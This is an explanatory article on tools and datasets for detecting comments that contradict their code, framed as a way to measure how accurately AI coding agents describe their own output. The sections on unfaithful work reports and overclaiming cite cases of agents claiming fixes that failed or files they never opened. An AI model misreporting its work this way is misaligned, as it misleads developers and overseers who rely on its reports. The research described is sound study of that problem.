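# Comment-code inconsistency as a measure of how accurately AI models describe their own output

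## What it means for a comment to contradict its code, and for a model to misdescribe its work

A computer program is text in a programming language, which a machine translates into instructions and carries out. Most programs also contain comments, which are passages of ordinary language written for people that the machine skips. Programmers divide their code into functions, which are named pieces that take some input and return a result or change something. The comment that describes a whole function is its documentation, or docstring. Someone who wants to use a function often reads only its documentation rather than its code.

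Computers ignore comments, so false comments don't affect how a program runs. Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* that most false comments arise when a programmer changes the code without updating the comment. The result is a comment-code inconsistency, in which the code's behaviour contradicts the comment's description of it. Such comments confuse the next programmer and can lead to new bugs, so software engineers have been building tools to find them since the 2000s.

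Large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce more text, now write code and its comments together. A coding agent is a model that also edits files and runs commands over many steps. It ends with a work report, which tells the user what it changed, checked and achieved. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), developers rarely follow each step, so the report is often their main source on what happened. Because the same system produces both the code and its description, tools that compare comments with code might measure how often a model misreports its own output, provided it is clear what counts as a contradiction.

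### A definition, and three kinds of mismatch

Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, give a formal definition. Let M be a piece of code and C its comment. Write f(M) for what M in fact does, and g(C) for what C means to a reader. The pair is inconsistent when

f(M) ≠ g(C).

In the paper's version, a programmer has just changed M into M′, and the test compares f(M′) with the old comment. What the code does is a matter of fact, since for any given input and circumstances it returns something, changes something or fails, but someone has to interpret the comment, and a word like "usually" leaves them some room.

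Taken literally, the inequality makes almost every pair inconsistent, because a one-line comment cannot mention everything that thirty lines of code do, and so f(M) and g(C) nearly always differ. A more usable definition splits C into separate claims and calls the pair inconsistent when the behaviour of M makes at least one of them false, so an omission is not a contradiction. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Its tool uses a language model to compare functions with their documentation, and separates direct mismatches and over-promises from under-promises.

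In a direct mismatch, the text conflicts with what the code does. Hoppscotch, an open-source tool for testing web services, has a function that returns the number of top-level collections a team owns. According to its documentation, the number returned is the highest "OrderIndex + 1". The function sorts the collections so that the highest index comes first, and then ends with this line:

```
return rootCollectionCount[0].orderIndex;
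```

The code does not add 1, but it may still be right. If the numbering starts at zero, three collections have the indices 0, 1 and 2, and the code returns 2 when it should return 3. If the numbering starts at one, the code is right and the comment is wrong. Xu and colleagues decline to guess in such cases because the function and its documentation do not contain the answer.

An over-promise describes behaviour that is absent from the code. The example that Xu and colleagues give comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The documentation of its function `set_test_mode` describes a record of whether pandas used numexpr, a library for fast arithmetic, with a further "True" stored after every successful use. The body of the function does only this:

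```
_TEST_MODE = v
_TEST_RESULT = []
```

The function sets a switch and empties a list, but no line in it stores a "True". In the source file, pandas' *Expressions*, the list `_TEST_RESULT` belongs to the whole file, and a separate function, `_store_test_result`, does the recording. The comment therefore overstates what M does if M is the single function, but it is a clumsy, roughly true description of what happens once the switch is on if M is the whole file. Any count of inconsistencies depends on this kind of choice about how much code to include.

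An under-promise is a comment that omits something the code does. In Tesseract, a program that recognises text in images, one function moves to the start of a list before it fetches the item at a given position. Its documentation does not mention the move, but users of the function do not need to know about it. Xu and colleagues treat under-promises as incompleteness and exclude them from their results as far as they can. That seems right for a detail this small, but not for a function that silently deleted a file. Omissions also matter more in work reports, where the reader may have no other way to learn that part of the job is missing.

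### What a comment can be about

Whether anyone can check a comment depends on what kind of claim it makes. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts comments by purpose: what a function does, how it does it, what properties it has, how to use it and why it exists. The first three are claims about behaviour. A reader can check one of the paper's examples, "Convert the byte[] to a secret key", by giving the function some bytes and looking at what it returns.

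A comment may also refer to other code. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) deals with comments in the Linux kernel that name functions which no longer exist. Finding such an error requires searching the rest of the program, not just the commented function, but it takes little judgement about meaning.

Claims about intended use are harder to check against the code. *MESIA* (2024) cites the comment "caller must hold rwlock", which means that any code calling the function must first take a lock, a mechanism that prevents two parts of a program from interfering with each other's changes to the same data. The function's own code may not show this rule. Searching the calling code can show whether every caller follows it, but if one doesn't, the caller is wrong and the comment is still correct. The code sometimes contradicts a rule of this kind, for instance when the function takes the lock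 itself, but more often it doesn't settle whether the rule is correct.

The reasons given in a comment mostly can't be checked against the code. Another example from Mu and colleagues reads "Get a copy of the map (for diagnostics)". A reader can confirm from the code that the function returns a copy, but not that somebody wanted the copy for diagnostics. *Issue Retrieval and Verification Enhanced Supplementary Code Comment Generation* (2025) describes a system that looks for such information, including design rationale, in issue reports, where users and developers discuss bugs and requests. One comment can easily mix all these kinds of content. Mu and colleagues reviewed 100 comments by hand and found an average of 2.81 different purposes in each, so a single verdict on a whole comment can hide the fact that it combines a true description with a reason that can't be checked.

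It also matters whether the comment or the code was written first. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) applies a similar division into what, how and why to comments that students wrote as instructions to a code-writing model. Because these comments specify what the code should do, a mismatch counts as an error in the code.

### Accurate descriptions and faithful explanations

Descriptive accuracy is agreement between a description and what it describes. One judges it by comparing the comment with the code, or the work report with the record of what the agent did. It doesn't matter who wrote the description or how they arrived at it. If someone documents a sorting function with "returns the list in ascending order" and the function does that, the description is accurate even if its author was guessing.

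Process faithfulness is agreement between a model's stated reasoning and the computation that produced its output. The stated reasoning may be a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before or while it answers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argue that human judges can assess only plausibility. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which a sound argument for the right answer is still unfaithful if the model reached that answer in a different way. Suppose a model explains that it chose a sorting method because the method keeps equal items in their original order. The method may have that property even if the model actually reproduced a familiar snippet from its training data. The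 code would be the same in either case, and nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that the conclusions from these tests vary across tasks and models.

The literature uses "faithfulness" and "descriptive accuracy" inconsistently. In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg list "descriptive accuracy" among other authors' names for faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that researchers confuse faithfulness to the user's input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Yang and colleagues call a work report unfaithful when it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's actions and results, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy in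 the terms used here.

### Describing one's own work

When a model documents code that someone else wrote, a false comment shows that it misread something. When it describes its own code or work, the description can go wrong in more ways. The model may describe its plan accurately and then fail to carry it out, or it may revise the code without updating the comment, as people do. A work report also covers actions and events that the finished code records little of, such as whether a command ran, which version a test checked, and where a change ended up.

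Yang and colleagues open with a case in which a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and told the user that the tables would now exist in time. After a restart the same errors appeared, because the routine had discarded all its database commands when it found that each chunk of them began with a comment. The agent had made the edit it described, but its claim about the effect was false. An agent can also fail at a task and accurately report the failure. Yang and colleagues also distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. If an agent says that a feature works and nothing in the record establishes it, the feature may still work, but the agent had no basis for saying so.

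A false statement is not necessarily a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. They define inaccuracy as holding a false belief. To tell the two apart, they first establish what the model believes by asking it neutral questions and checking that its answers agree. Comparing a comment with its code does not reveal what the model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, concludes that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

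In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by defining overclaiming without reference to intent. They say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its context contradicts, such as reporting that it read a file it never opened. The model had access to the contrary evidence, which can't be assumed when it misstates a fact from outside its context. Even so, the measure gives the rate of false reports without showing how many were lies.

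### Finding inconsistencies and scoring the detectors

Panthaplackel and colleagues distinguish two settings for detecting inconsistent comments. Just-in-time detection happens when someone changes the code, and the detector can compare the old and new versions. In their example, a comment describes the result of a method called `nodeIds()` as an array, and a programmer then changes the method to return a set, a different kind of collection. Comparing the versions shows exactly which change made the word "array" wrong. Post hoc detection has only the finished version, so the detector must identify which part of the code each phrase describes without an earlier version to compare. When a model writes a new function and its comment together, no earlier version exists in which the two agreed, so only post hoc detection applies. When an agent edits existing code, both versions exist, so just-in-time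 detection is also possible.

A few standard measures describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a project has 100 documented functions, of which 10 contradict their documentation. A detector flags 16 functions and is right about 8 of them.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 8 / 16 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of real inconsistencies caught | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
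| Specificity | Share of consistent functions left unflagged | 82 / 90 ≈ 0.91 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.80 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62 |
| Flag rate | Share of all functions flagged | 16 / 100 = 16% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. A detector that flags all 100 functions has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is about 0.18. Unlike the other measures, the flag rate is easy to compute because it doesn't require knowing which functions are truly inconsistent. It is also easy to mistake for the true rate of inconsistency. In this example, the flag rate is 16%, while the true rate is 10%.

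Every measure except the flag rate needs a source of correct answers. Code can provide one because, unlike most things that language models describe, it can be run. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `startsWithAny`, a function in a widely used Java library that checks whether a text begins with any of several given strings. Its documentation described the comparison as case insensitive, so that "HELLO World!" would count as beginning with "hell". The comparison is actually case sensitive, but it happens several layers down, in other functions, so a person who reads only this function and its documentation can easily miss the conflict. Calling the function with those two strings shows that the documentation was wrong, and the developers later corrected the one incorrect word.

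Running code gives firmer evidence of conflict than of agreement. A failed test reveals a contradiction, provided the test captures what the documentation means. If every test passes, the tests may still have missed the input that would have exposed the error, so Kiecker and colleagues do not treat passing tests as proof of consistency.

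## Turning comments into rules and tests

Early detectors couldn't compare English with code directly, so they converted part of the comment into something a program could check. Some extracted a rule and searched the code for places that broke it. Others wrote a test and ran the code to check whether it behaved as the comment described. The conversion determined which comments a detector could cover, and mistakes in it caused many of the false alarms.

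### Rules about locks and null values

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) built *iComment*, which they believed was the first tool for finding inconsistencies between ordinary-language comments and code. It checks comments in C and C++ programs about which locks a function needs and which functions may call which others. Its rules follow twelve templates, such as "R must be claimed before entering F", where R is a resource like a lock and F is a function.

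The tool first selects sentences that contain a topic word such as "lock" and a word that often accompanies it, such as "hold" or "acquire". A decision tree, a classifier made of a sequence of simple questions, then matches each sentence to a template or discards it. Tan, Yuan and colleagues trained the tree on a few hundred sentences they labelled by hand. The tool gets the names of the lock and the function from the grammar of the sentence and the code next to it. Finally, a static checker, which examines code without running it, searches possible paths through the program for one that breaks the rule.

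In a Linux device driver, the function `reset_hardware` has the comment "Caller must hold instance lock!". Another function in the driver called it without taking the lock, which the Linux developers confirmed was a bug and fixed. In a similar case with a nearly identical comment, Mozilla's developers replied that the lock was unnecessary and the comment should have been removed. To guess whether the code or the comment is wrong, iComment counts how many places in the program follow the rule. If more than about 80% do, it treats the exceptions as bugs.

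Tan, Yuan and colleagues ran the tool on Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache, about 10 million lines in total. It extracted 1,832 rules and reported 98 inconsistencies, of which they judged 60 to be real, a precision of 0.61. They classed 33 of these as bugs and 27 as bad comments, and developers had confirmed 19 by publication. The four programs contained about 1.8 million lines of comments, so the tool found roughly one checkable rule per thousand lines of comments.

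*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that checks Java comments by running the code. Java's standard documentation format, Javadoc, has tags such as `@param` for an input and `@throws` for an exception, which is an error signal that interrupts the function. The tool deals only with comments about null, the value that stands for "no object". If a word like "not" or "never" occurs within three words of "null" in the description of an input, the tool infers that passing null should cause an exception. If "null" occurs without such a word, it infers that the function should run normally. A `@throws` tag that mentions null specifies which exception to expect. A random test generator then calls the functions, often with null as an input, and the tool reports any behaviour that conflicts with the inferred rule.

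For example, the date library JodaTime had a function `setPeriod` whose documentation described one input as "the chronology to use, not null". A generated test passed null, and the function threw no exception. The developers changed the documentation. "Not null" could also be an instruction to callers, in which case the function may do anything if they pass null. Tan, Marinov and colleagues acknowledge this reading, but they chose the stricter one because a library can't rely on its callers to follow instructions.

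In hand-checked samples, the tool interpreted 97% to 100% of the tags correctly, but only 29 of its 68 reports were right, a precision of 0.43. It was right in 22 of 30 reports where the documentation called for an exception and none occurred, but in only 4 of 34 where an exception occurred that the documentation seemed to rule out. Often that exception had another cause, such as a different input or a null value left over from an earlier call. Only 11 of the 39 false alarms came from misreading the reported function's documentation. In one of them, the tool took the phrase "if non-null" as a ban on null.

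These figures show why accurate reading doesn't guarantee accurate alarms. Most documentation is correct and produces no alarm, so misreadings make up a much larger share of the reports than of the comments. The random tests exercised only 433 of the 2,479 rules the tool had inferred, so it may have missed many inconsistencies. Developers had fixed five of the reported cases when the paper appeared, or 12 according to the slides for the conference talk, *@tComment* (2012).

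### Trading breadth for precision

Jdoctor, a later tool for Java, covers a wider range of claims. It translates Javadoc into conditions that must hold before a call, conditions that hold after a normal return, and circumstances that cause an exception. Generated tests are then used to find violations. As Kiecker and colleagues point out, Jdoctor handles only the text under `@param`, `@return` and `@throws`, so it misses the free text above those tags.

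RustC4 covers less, but more of its alarms are correct. Zhang, Liu and colleagues designed it for Rust and describe it in *Leveraging Large Language Model to Assist Detecting Rust Code Comment Inconsistency*. A language model extracts three kinds of constraint from the comment: the range of an integer, whether a collection may be empty, and which positions in a collection are valid. A static analysis extracts the same kinds of constraint from the code, and the tool compares the two sets. Xu and colleagues report precision above 0.95 for both RustC4 and MPChecker, which checks documented constraints between several inputs of a Python function.

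Ranges and positions leave little room for interpretation in either the comment or the code, but most comments don't contain any. *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* argues that existing detectors typically look for fixed patterns and so can't find the variety of inconsistencies that occur in practice. Xu and colleagues instead accepted lower precision in their own tool so that it could cover any kind of claim. But a narrow topic doesn't guarantee high precision. @tComment covers only null values, yet most of its alarms were false because its tests often couldn't identify what had caused an exception.

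A comment that mentions a function by name makes a very narrow claim, that the function exists. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* presents ReCite, a tool that checks such claims in the Linux kernel by finding every name in a comment that is followed by "()". It found 83,241 of these mentions in a 2025 version of the kernel and could not match 8,258 of them to a function. Most of the unmatched mentions were not outdated, because kernel programmers use "kexec()" as a verb, abbreviate long names, and refer to compiler functions.

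ReCite therefore searches the version history and keeps only names that matched a function when the comment was written. A language model identifies the function the comment referred to and checks whether later changes renamed, split or removed it. This left 869 alarms. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found 178 correct, a precision of 0.89. They also sent 75 patches to the kernel's maintainers, including some they had written themselves, and the maintainers accepted 50.

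ReCite's recall is much less certain. The researchers checked 200 mentions that the tool had not flagged, found two outdated names, and reported a recall of 98.9% on the combined sample of 400. But in the kernel, unflagged mentions outnumber flagged ones by about 95 to 1, so two in 200 would mean about 820 missed cases, compared with roughly 770 correct alarms. Two cases are a weak basis for an estimate, but another sample in the paper supports this one. Among 400 mentions that had matched no function even when they were new, 65 were misspelled or already obsolete names, which suggests about 1,170 in the whole kernel. ReCite's alarms are reliable, but it probably finds fewer than half of the wrong function names.

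### Document testing

Language models can write a test for almost any description of behaviour, so a detector no longer needs a fixed set of templates. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, call this approach document testing. They applied it to comments that a model had written for existing Java functions, using part of a set of 540 that they had labelled by hand. The procedure has five steps:

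1. The tool collects the comment, the function's name and inputs, the name of its class and the code that creates objects of that class. It also collects some of the project's existing tests as examples. It withholds the body of the function, because a model that saw the code might write tests to fit it, and those would pass even if the comment was wrong.
2. A language model lists the testable properties in the comment, each in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
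3. For each property, the model writes three tests.
4. The tool adds the tests to the project, compiles them and runs them. It ignores any that don't compile.
5. The numbers of passes and failures give the comment a score.

According to one comment in the study, a function that looks up a value in a table returns null if it doesn't recognise the column key. The model wrote a test that requested a column called "UnknownCol" and checked for null, but the function threw an exception. A developer can see from this test which phrase in the comment is false, and can run the test to confirm the error.

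A single failed test doesn't prove that a comment is wrong, since the model may have written a bad test. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the results of several tests using Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes when the comment is inaccurate. They assume that p₁ is greater than p₂. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

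Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a comment is accurate by p₁/p₂ for a pass, and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂) for a failure. If the results are independent of each other once the comment's accuracy is known, n passes and m failures give

odds after = odds before × (p₁/p₂)ⁿ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))ᵐ.

Suppose tests pass 80% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones, and that 80% of comments are accurate. Each pass multiplies the odds that a comment is accurate by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2.

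| Results | Odds that the comment is accurate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 4 | 80% |
| Five passes, one failure | 4 × (4/3)⁵ × 1/2 ≈ 8.4 | 89% |
| Three passes, three failures | 4 × (4/3)³ × (1/2)³ ≈ 1.2 | 54% |

Even when three of six tests fail, the comment is slightly more likely to be accurate than not, because accurate comments and bad tests are both common.

Ranking comments doesn't require the full probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

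log(odds after) = log(odds before) + n log(p₁/p₂) − m log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)).

The term for the odds before testing is the same for every comment, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Dropping it and dividing by log(p₁/p₂), which is positive, gives the score:

score = n − w × m, where w = log((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)) / log(p₁/p₂).

Kang and colleagues print the fraction for w upside down, but the version used here follows from the line before it in their paper. In the example, w is log 2 / log(4/3), or about 2.4, so one failure cancels out about 2.4 passes.

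For the main experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote both the comments and the tests. Kang and colleagues used the 141 comments that they could label without doubt. They measured the ranking by its ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Document testing reached 0.67, which is modest, but none of the nine other methods they tried, including trained classifiers and direct questions to a language model, had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. The 0.67 applies only to errors about behaviour, because they left out comments that were wrong about intent or that referred to code that doesn't exist.

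As a filter, the score removes many accurate comments along with the inaccurate ones. Kang and colleagues describe a cutoff that rejects 46% of the inaccurate comments and keeps 72% of the accurate ones. If 80 of 100 comments are accurate, this filter keeps about 68, of which 58 are accurate. It discards 22 accurate comments and raises the share of accurate ones only from 80% to 84%.

The ranking worked best when w was above 10. At such weights, the number of failures almost entirely determined the ranking, and passes served as a tiebreaker. The simple model's formula gives a w below p₁/(1 − p₁) for any value of p₂. If accurate comments pass 80% of their tests, that limit is 4. For w to exceed 10, they would have to pass more than ten of every eleven tests.

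Kang and colleagues attribute the high weight to how they labelled the comments. They labelled a comment inaccurate if any statement in it was false, so passes on nine true statements provide little evidence about the tenth. The three tests of a false statement also tend to fail together, which breaks the assumption of independence. Scoring each statement separately would avoid the first problem and let the reader see which part of the comment to distrust.

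Tests based on accurate comments sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to the comments' content. In one case, nearly all the tests needed a file that didn't exist, so they failed whatever the function did. In another, the comment was only a warning that a function was no longer supported and might be removed in a future version. The model made up a rule that calling the function would have no effect, and wrote a test for it. The function still worked, so the test failed.

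METAMON works in the opposite direction. It generates tests that record what the code currently does, then prompts a language model to judge whether that behaviour agrees with the documentation. On 9,482 pairs of code and documentation from five Java projects, it had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. Kiecker and colleagues doubt the labels used to calculate these figures, because the data came from a collection of known bugs, with artificial errors added, and a bug in an unusual case doesn't necessarily contradict the documentation. They also note that METAMON handles only the `@param` and `@return` tags.

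### Checking the tests with regenerated code

Kiecker and colleagues designed their tool, CASCADE, to filter out bad tests. It begins much like document testing: a language model lists behaviours from the documentation and writes tests for them, and the tool runs the tests on the existing code. If any test fails, the model also writes a new body for the function, working from its documentation and with the original body removed. The tool then runs the same tests on the new version. Each test has four possible outcomes:

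| Original code | Regenerated code | What CASCADE infers |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | No sign of a conflict |
| Fails | Passes | Evidence of an inconsistency |
| Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong, so it doesn't count |
| Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong, so the tool raises no alarm for this function |

CASCADE raises an alarm only if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the regenerated code, and no test does the reverse. For example, the documentation for `startsWithAny` wrongly described it as case insensitive, and one test checks that "HELLO World!" begins with "hell". The original code fails this test, while code that follows the documentation passes it, so CASCADE raises an alarm. If the model had misread the documentation and written a test requiring the text to begin with all the given strings instead of any one of them, both the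 original and correctly regenerated code would fail, and CASCADE would ignore the test. On average, about two of the eight or so tests per function failed on both versions.

To evaluate the tool, Kiecker and colleagues needed real inconsistencies in code that still ran. They searched 4,474 sets of changes from 28 Java projects for cases where a developer had corrected the documentation but not changed the code. They found 107 such functions and could run 71 of them. The corrected versions supplied 71 consistent pairs, and 743 other documented functions from the same classes brought the number of consistent pairs to 814. The labels for those 743 are weaker because they rest on the assumption that a developer who fixed one description would have fixed any others that were wrong.

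On the 71 inconsistent functions and their corrected versions, CASCADE caught 15 inconsistencies and raised two false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. Real projects contain many more consistent functions than inconsistent ones, and with nine consistent functions for each inconsistent one, precision fell to 0.39. CASCADE wrongly flagged only 31 of all 814 consistent pairs, or about 4%, but that was still about twice the number of inconsistencies it caught.

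Without the regenerated code, CASCADE would have caught 41 of the 71 inconsistencies, with 27 false alarms. The second stage eliminated 25 false alarms and 26 correct ones. That may be worthwhile for a developer who has to check every alarm, but not for anyone estimating how often documentation is wrong. Both remaining false alarms occurred because the documentation left something unspecified and the model made the same wrong assumption in the test and in the new code. The second stage can't detect such errors, because the same model writes both.

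Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on current projects in Java, C# and Rust. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have fixed 10 of them. In the nine projects for which they give counts, the tool raised 74 alarms across 7,756 functions. Thirty of the alarms were correct, though 17 of those were too minor to report. The resulting precision of 0.41 is close to the 0.39 above, though it comes mostly from a weaker model than the one in the main evaluation.

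Some of the faults were in the code. Bogus, a C# library that generates fake data, has a function documented as giving a random number between any two limits, but a rounding error made it crash when the lower limit was very large. In RustQuant, a library for financial calculations, a function that sets a value returned the difference between the old and new values, which its documentation didn't mention. This omission is not a contradiction under the definition used so far, but the model had assumed that the function would return the new value and had written tests that checked for it. Tests written from documentation can therefore also check conventions that the documentation never states.

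### What tests cannot reach

A test compares a comment with what the code does, so it can't detect an error about what the developer intended. Kang and colleagues describe a function that sets the compression method for an archive file. The model's comment allowed any method on a list, while the developer's comment allowed only four of them. Neither the function nor its class contains that restriction, so running the code wouldn't reveal the mistake. Tests can't check the reasons given in a comment either, since the code runs the same way whatever its purpose.

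Other comments describe behaviour that a test could check if the code would run. Kiecker and colleagues dropped 36 of their 107 inconsistent functions because they couldn't get the old projects to compile. They also left out private functions, which other parts of a program can't call directly, and abstract ones, which have no body to run. A device driver may need particular hardware to run. A missing lock like the one in `reset_hardware` may cause an error only when two parts of the program run at the same moment, so an ordinary test could pass many times without exposing it. iComment could find that bug because it checked the code without running it.

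If the tests for a function still don't compile after three repair attempts, CASCADE records no inconsistency for that function. A program with few alarms may therefore have accurate documentation, or it may contain a lot of code that the tool couldn't test.

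## Trained classifiers and the datasets behind them

A trained classifier can judge code that won't run and comments that fit no template. It needs tens of thousands of training examples, each a comment and some code labeled "consistent" or "inconsistent". Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to check one flagged function by hand, and at ten minutes each, 40,000 examples would take more than 6,600 hours. Most researchers have instead derived the labels automatically from the histories of software projects, so the classifiers' scores depend on how good those labels are.

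### Labels from version histories

Panthaplackel and colleagues built the dataset behind most of this work, which later papers call JITDATA. They searched open-source Java projects for commits, which are saved sets of changes, in which a programmer had changed a function. Let C₁ and M₁ be the comment and the function before the commit, and C₂ and M₂ the same two after it. The dataset pairs the old comment C₁ with the new function M₂ and labels the pair by a simple rule:

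- inconsistent if C₁ ≠ C₂, because the programmer presumably rewrote the comment to fit the new code;
- consistent if C₁ = C₂, because the programmer presumably saw that the comment was still true.

The rule works well for `lookupField`, a function in the database project Apache Calcite Avatica. According to its comment, the function returned the position number of a field. A programmer changed the function to return the field itself, which made the old comment false.

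The examples cover `@param` tags, `@return` tags and summaries, which are the first sentences of main descriptions. The search produced 182,701 examples, of which 21,218 (12%) were labeled "inconsistent". Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded most of the consistent ones to make the two classes equal. The final dataset has 40,688 examples from 1,518 projects, and no project appears in both the training and the test data.

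The rule can label a wrong comment consistent and a correct comment inconsistent. Zhong and colleagues quote the comment on a function in Spring Data MongoDB: "Parses the output collection from the raw DBObject result." A programmer changed the function's input type from `DBObject` to `Document` but did not update the comment. The rule would label this pair consistent, although the comment names the wrong type. If someone corrected the type in the comment, and a later programmer edited the return statement and changed "Parses" to "Extracts" in the same commit, the rule would label the old wording inconsistent, although it was true before and after that edit.

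Panthaplackel and colleagues expected both problems. They used only popular projects, where programmers are more likely to keep comments up to date. They also discarded comment edits that looked like spelling or formatting corrections, and required a related change in the code, such as a new return type. Some errors still got through. *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model* (Rong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample from its training data in which the old comment reads "returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry". The programmer corrected only the two misspellings, but the example trains the model to answer that the comment is inconsistent with the code.

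To get a cleaner test, one member of the Panthaplackel team checked examples by hand until they had 300 good ones. About 26% to 28% of the examples labeled inconsistent and 8% to 12% of those labeled consistent had a wrong or uncertain label, or a comment not worth testing, such as "document me".

### The audit and the cleaned dataset

Zhong and colleagues found a higher error rate when they audited the inconsistent class. They sampled 600 of its pairs, 200 for each kind of comment. Two team members labelled every pair independently, then resolved their disagreements. Of the 600 pairs, 274 (45.67%) were not real inconsistencies. Weighting the three kinds of comment by their shares of the dataset barely changes this figure.

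In 219 of the 274 mislabelled pairs, the programmer had added or removed information. For example, one programmer shortened "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". The original was more specific but still true. In the other 55 pairs, the programmer had corrected typos, changed capitalisation or made small changes to the wording. Summaries were mislabelled most often (111 of 200).

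Zhong and colleagues then made a cleaned dataset, CCIBench, in three steps:

1. They removed 337 duplicates, which left 40,351 examples.
2. They wrote rules to remove pairs in which the comment had changed only trivially. One rule covers typos: a single word changed, by fewer than four letters, and the old word doesn't occur in the old code.
3. They gave the comment and the code to three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and kept a pair if at least two of them judged it inconsistent. The prompt told the models to ignore typos and unclear wording, and to answer "inconsistent" only if the comment contradicted the return type, the function's name and inputs, or its logic.

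Zhong and colleagues describe CCIBench as 22,360 verified cases of inconsistency, but this total appears to include consistent pairs. In the test portion, 1,065 of the 2,130 examples are inconsistent. If half of the rest are too, CCIBench contains about 11,180 inconsistent pairs, or 55% of the 20,344 in JITDATA. That is close to the 54% that the human auditors judged to be real, although the models may have kept different pairs from those the auditors would have chosen.

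The vote also introduces errors. A contradiction that two of the three models miss is left out of the dataset, including its test set, so CCIBench probably contains too few of the inconsistencies that are hard for language models to detect. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If each model misjudged 20% of pairs independently, the majority would misjudge about 10%, but if all three misjudged the same pairs, the figure would stay at 20%. Zhong and colleagues chose models with different training to reduce this risk. They don't report how often the vote agreed with their own 600 labels, which would have tested its accuracy directly.

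The models may also have been too strict. In the sample answer printed with the prompt, a model rejects "Returns a collection of wires" because the function returns a map of sets of wires. A Java map isn't technically a `Collection`, but many programmers would accept the word in its ordinary sense.

Such a dataset is also a problem for judging comments written by language models. If the model that wrote a comment misreads code in the same way as the models that voted on the data, a detector trained on those votes will tend to repeat the mistake. The vote, as described, also does not cover the consistent half of the data, so outdated comments in that half are still labeled correct.

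### Five classifiers

Panthaplackel and colleagues trained a classifier, Deep-JIT, on their own data. It is a neural network, a program whose output depends on many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. One part of the network converts each word of the comment into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it. A second part does the same for the code, represented as a sequence of symbols, a tree of its grammatical structure, or both. An attention mechanism then weighs how much each piece of code matters to each word of the comment, and the last layer classifies the comment as consistent or inconsistent with the code. In the just-in-time version, the network receives the edit, with tags that mark what the programmer kept, inserted, deleted or replaced.

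Deep-JIT performed much better when given the edit. With only the finished code, its F1 was 0.66 to 0.67. A detector that flags everything would also have an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Deep-JIT's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, was better than chance at 59% to 65%. With the edit, its F1 rose to about 0.77, and to about 0.80 when Panthaplackel and colleagues added hand-designed clues such as whether a comment word also occurs in the code. They also tried a rule that flags a comment if any of its words matches a word deleted or replaced in the code. This rule had an F1 of 0.68, slightly higher than the networks given only the finished code.

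Dau, Guo and Bui (2023), in *DocChecker*, improved the post hoc score by starting from UniXcoder, a network with 124 million parameters already trained on a large body of code and text. They trained it further on three tasks. The first, contrastive learning, teaches the network to represent matching code and comments with similar numbers and mismatched ones with different numbers. The second is deciding whether a pair matches, and the third is writing a comment for a piece of code. After final training on JITDATA, DocChecker reached a post hoc F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-3.5 prompted without examples.

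Rong and colleagues built C4RLLaMA, a much larger model, by fine-tuning CodeLlama, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, on JITDATA. The model first writes a verdict and then, if it finds an inconsistency, a corrected comment. Half of the training signal concerns the verdict alone, so that the longer task of writing comments doesn't dominate training. Rong and colleagues also used label smoothing, which discourages the model from becoming fully certain of any label, because they knew that some labels were wrong. C4RLLaMA's post hoc F1 was 0.89.

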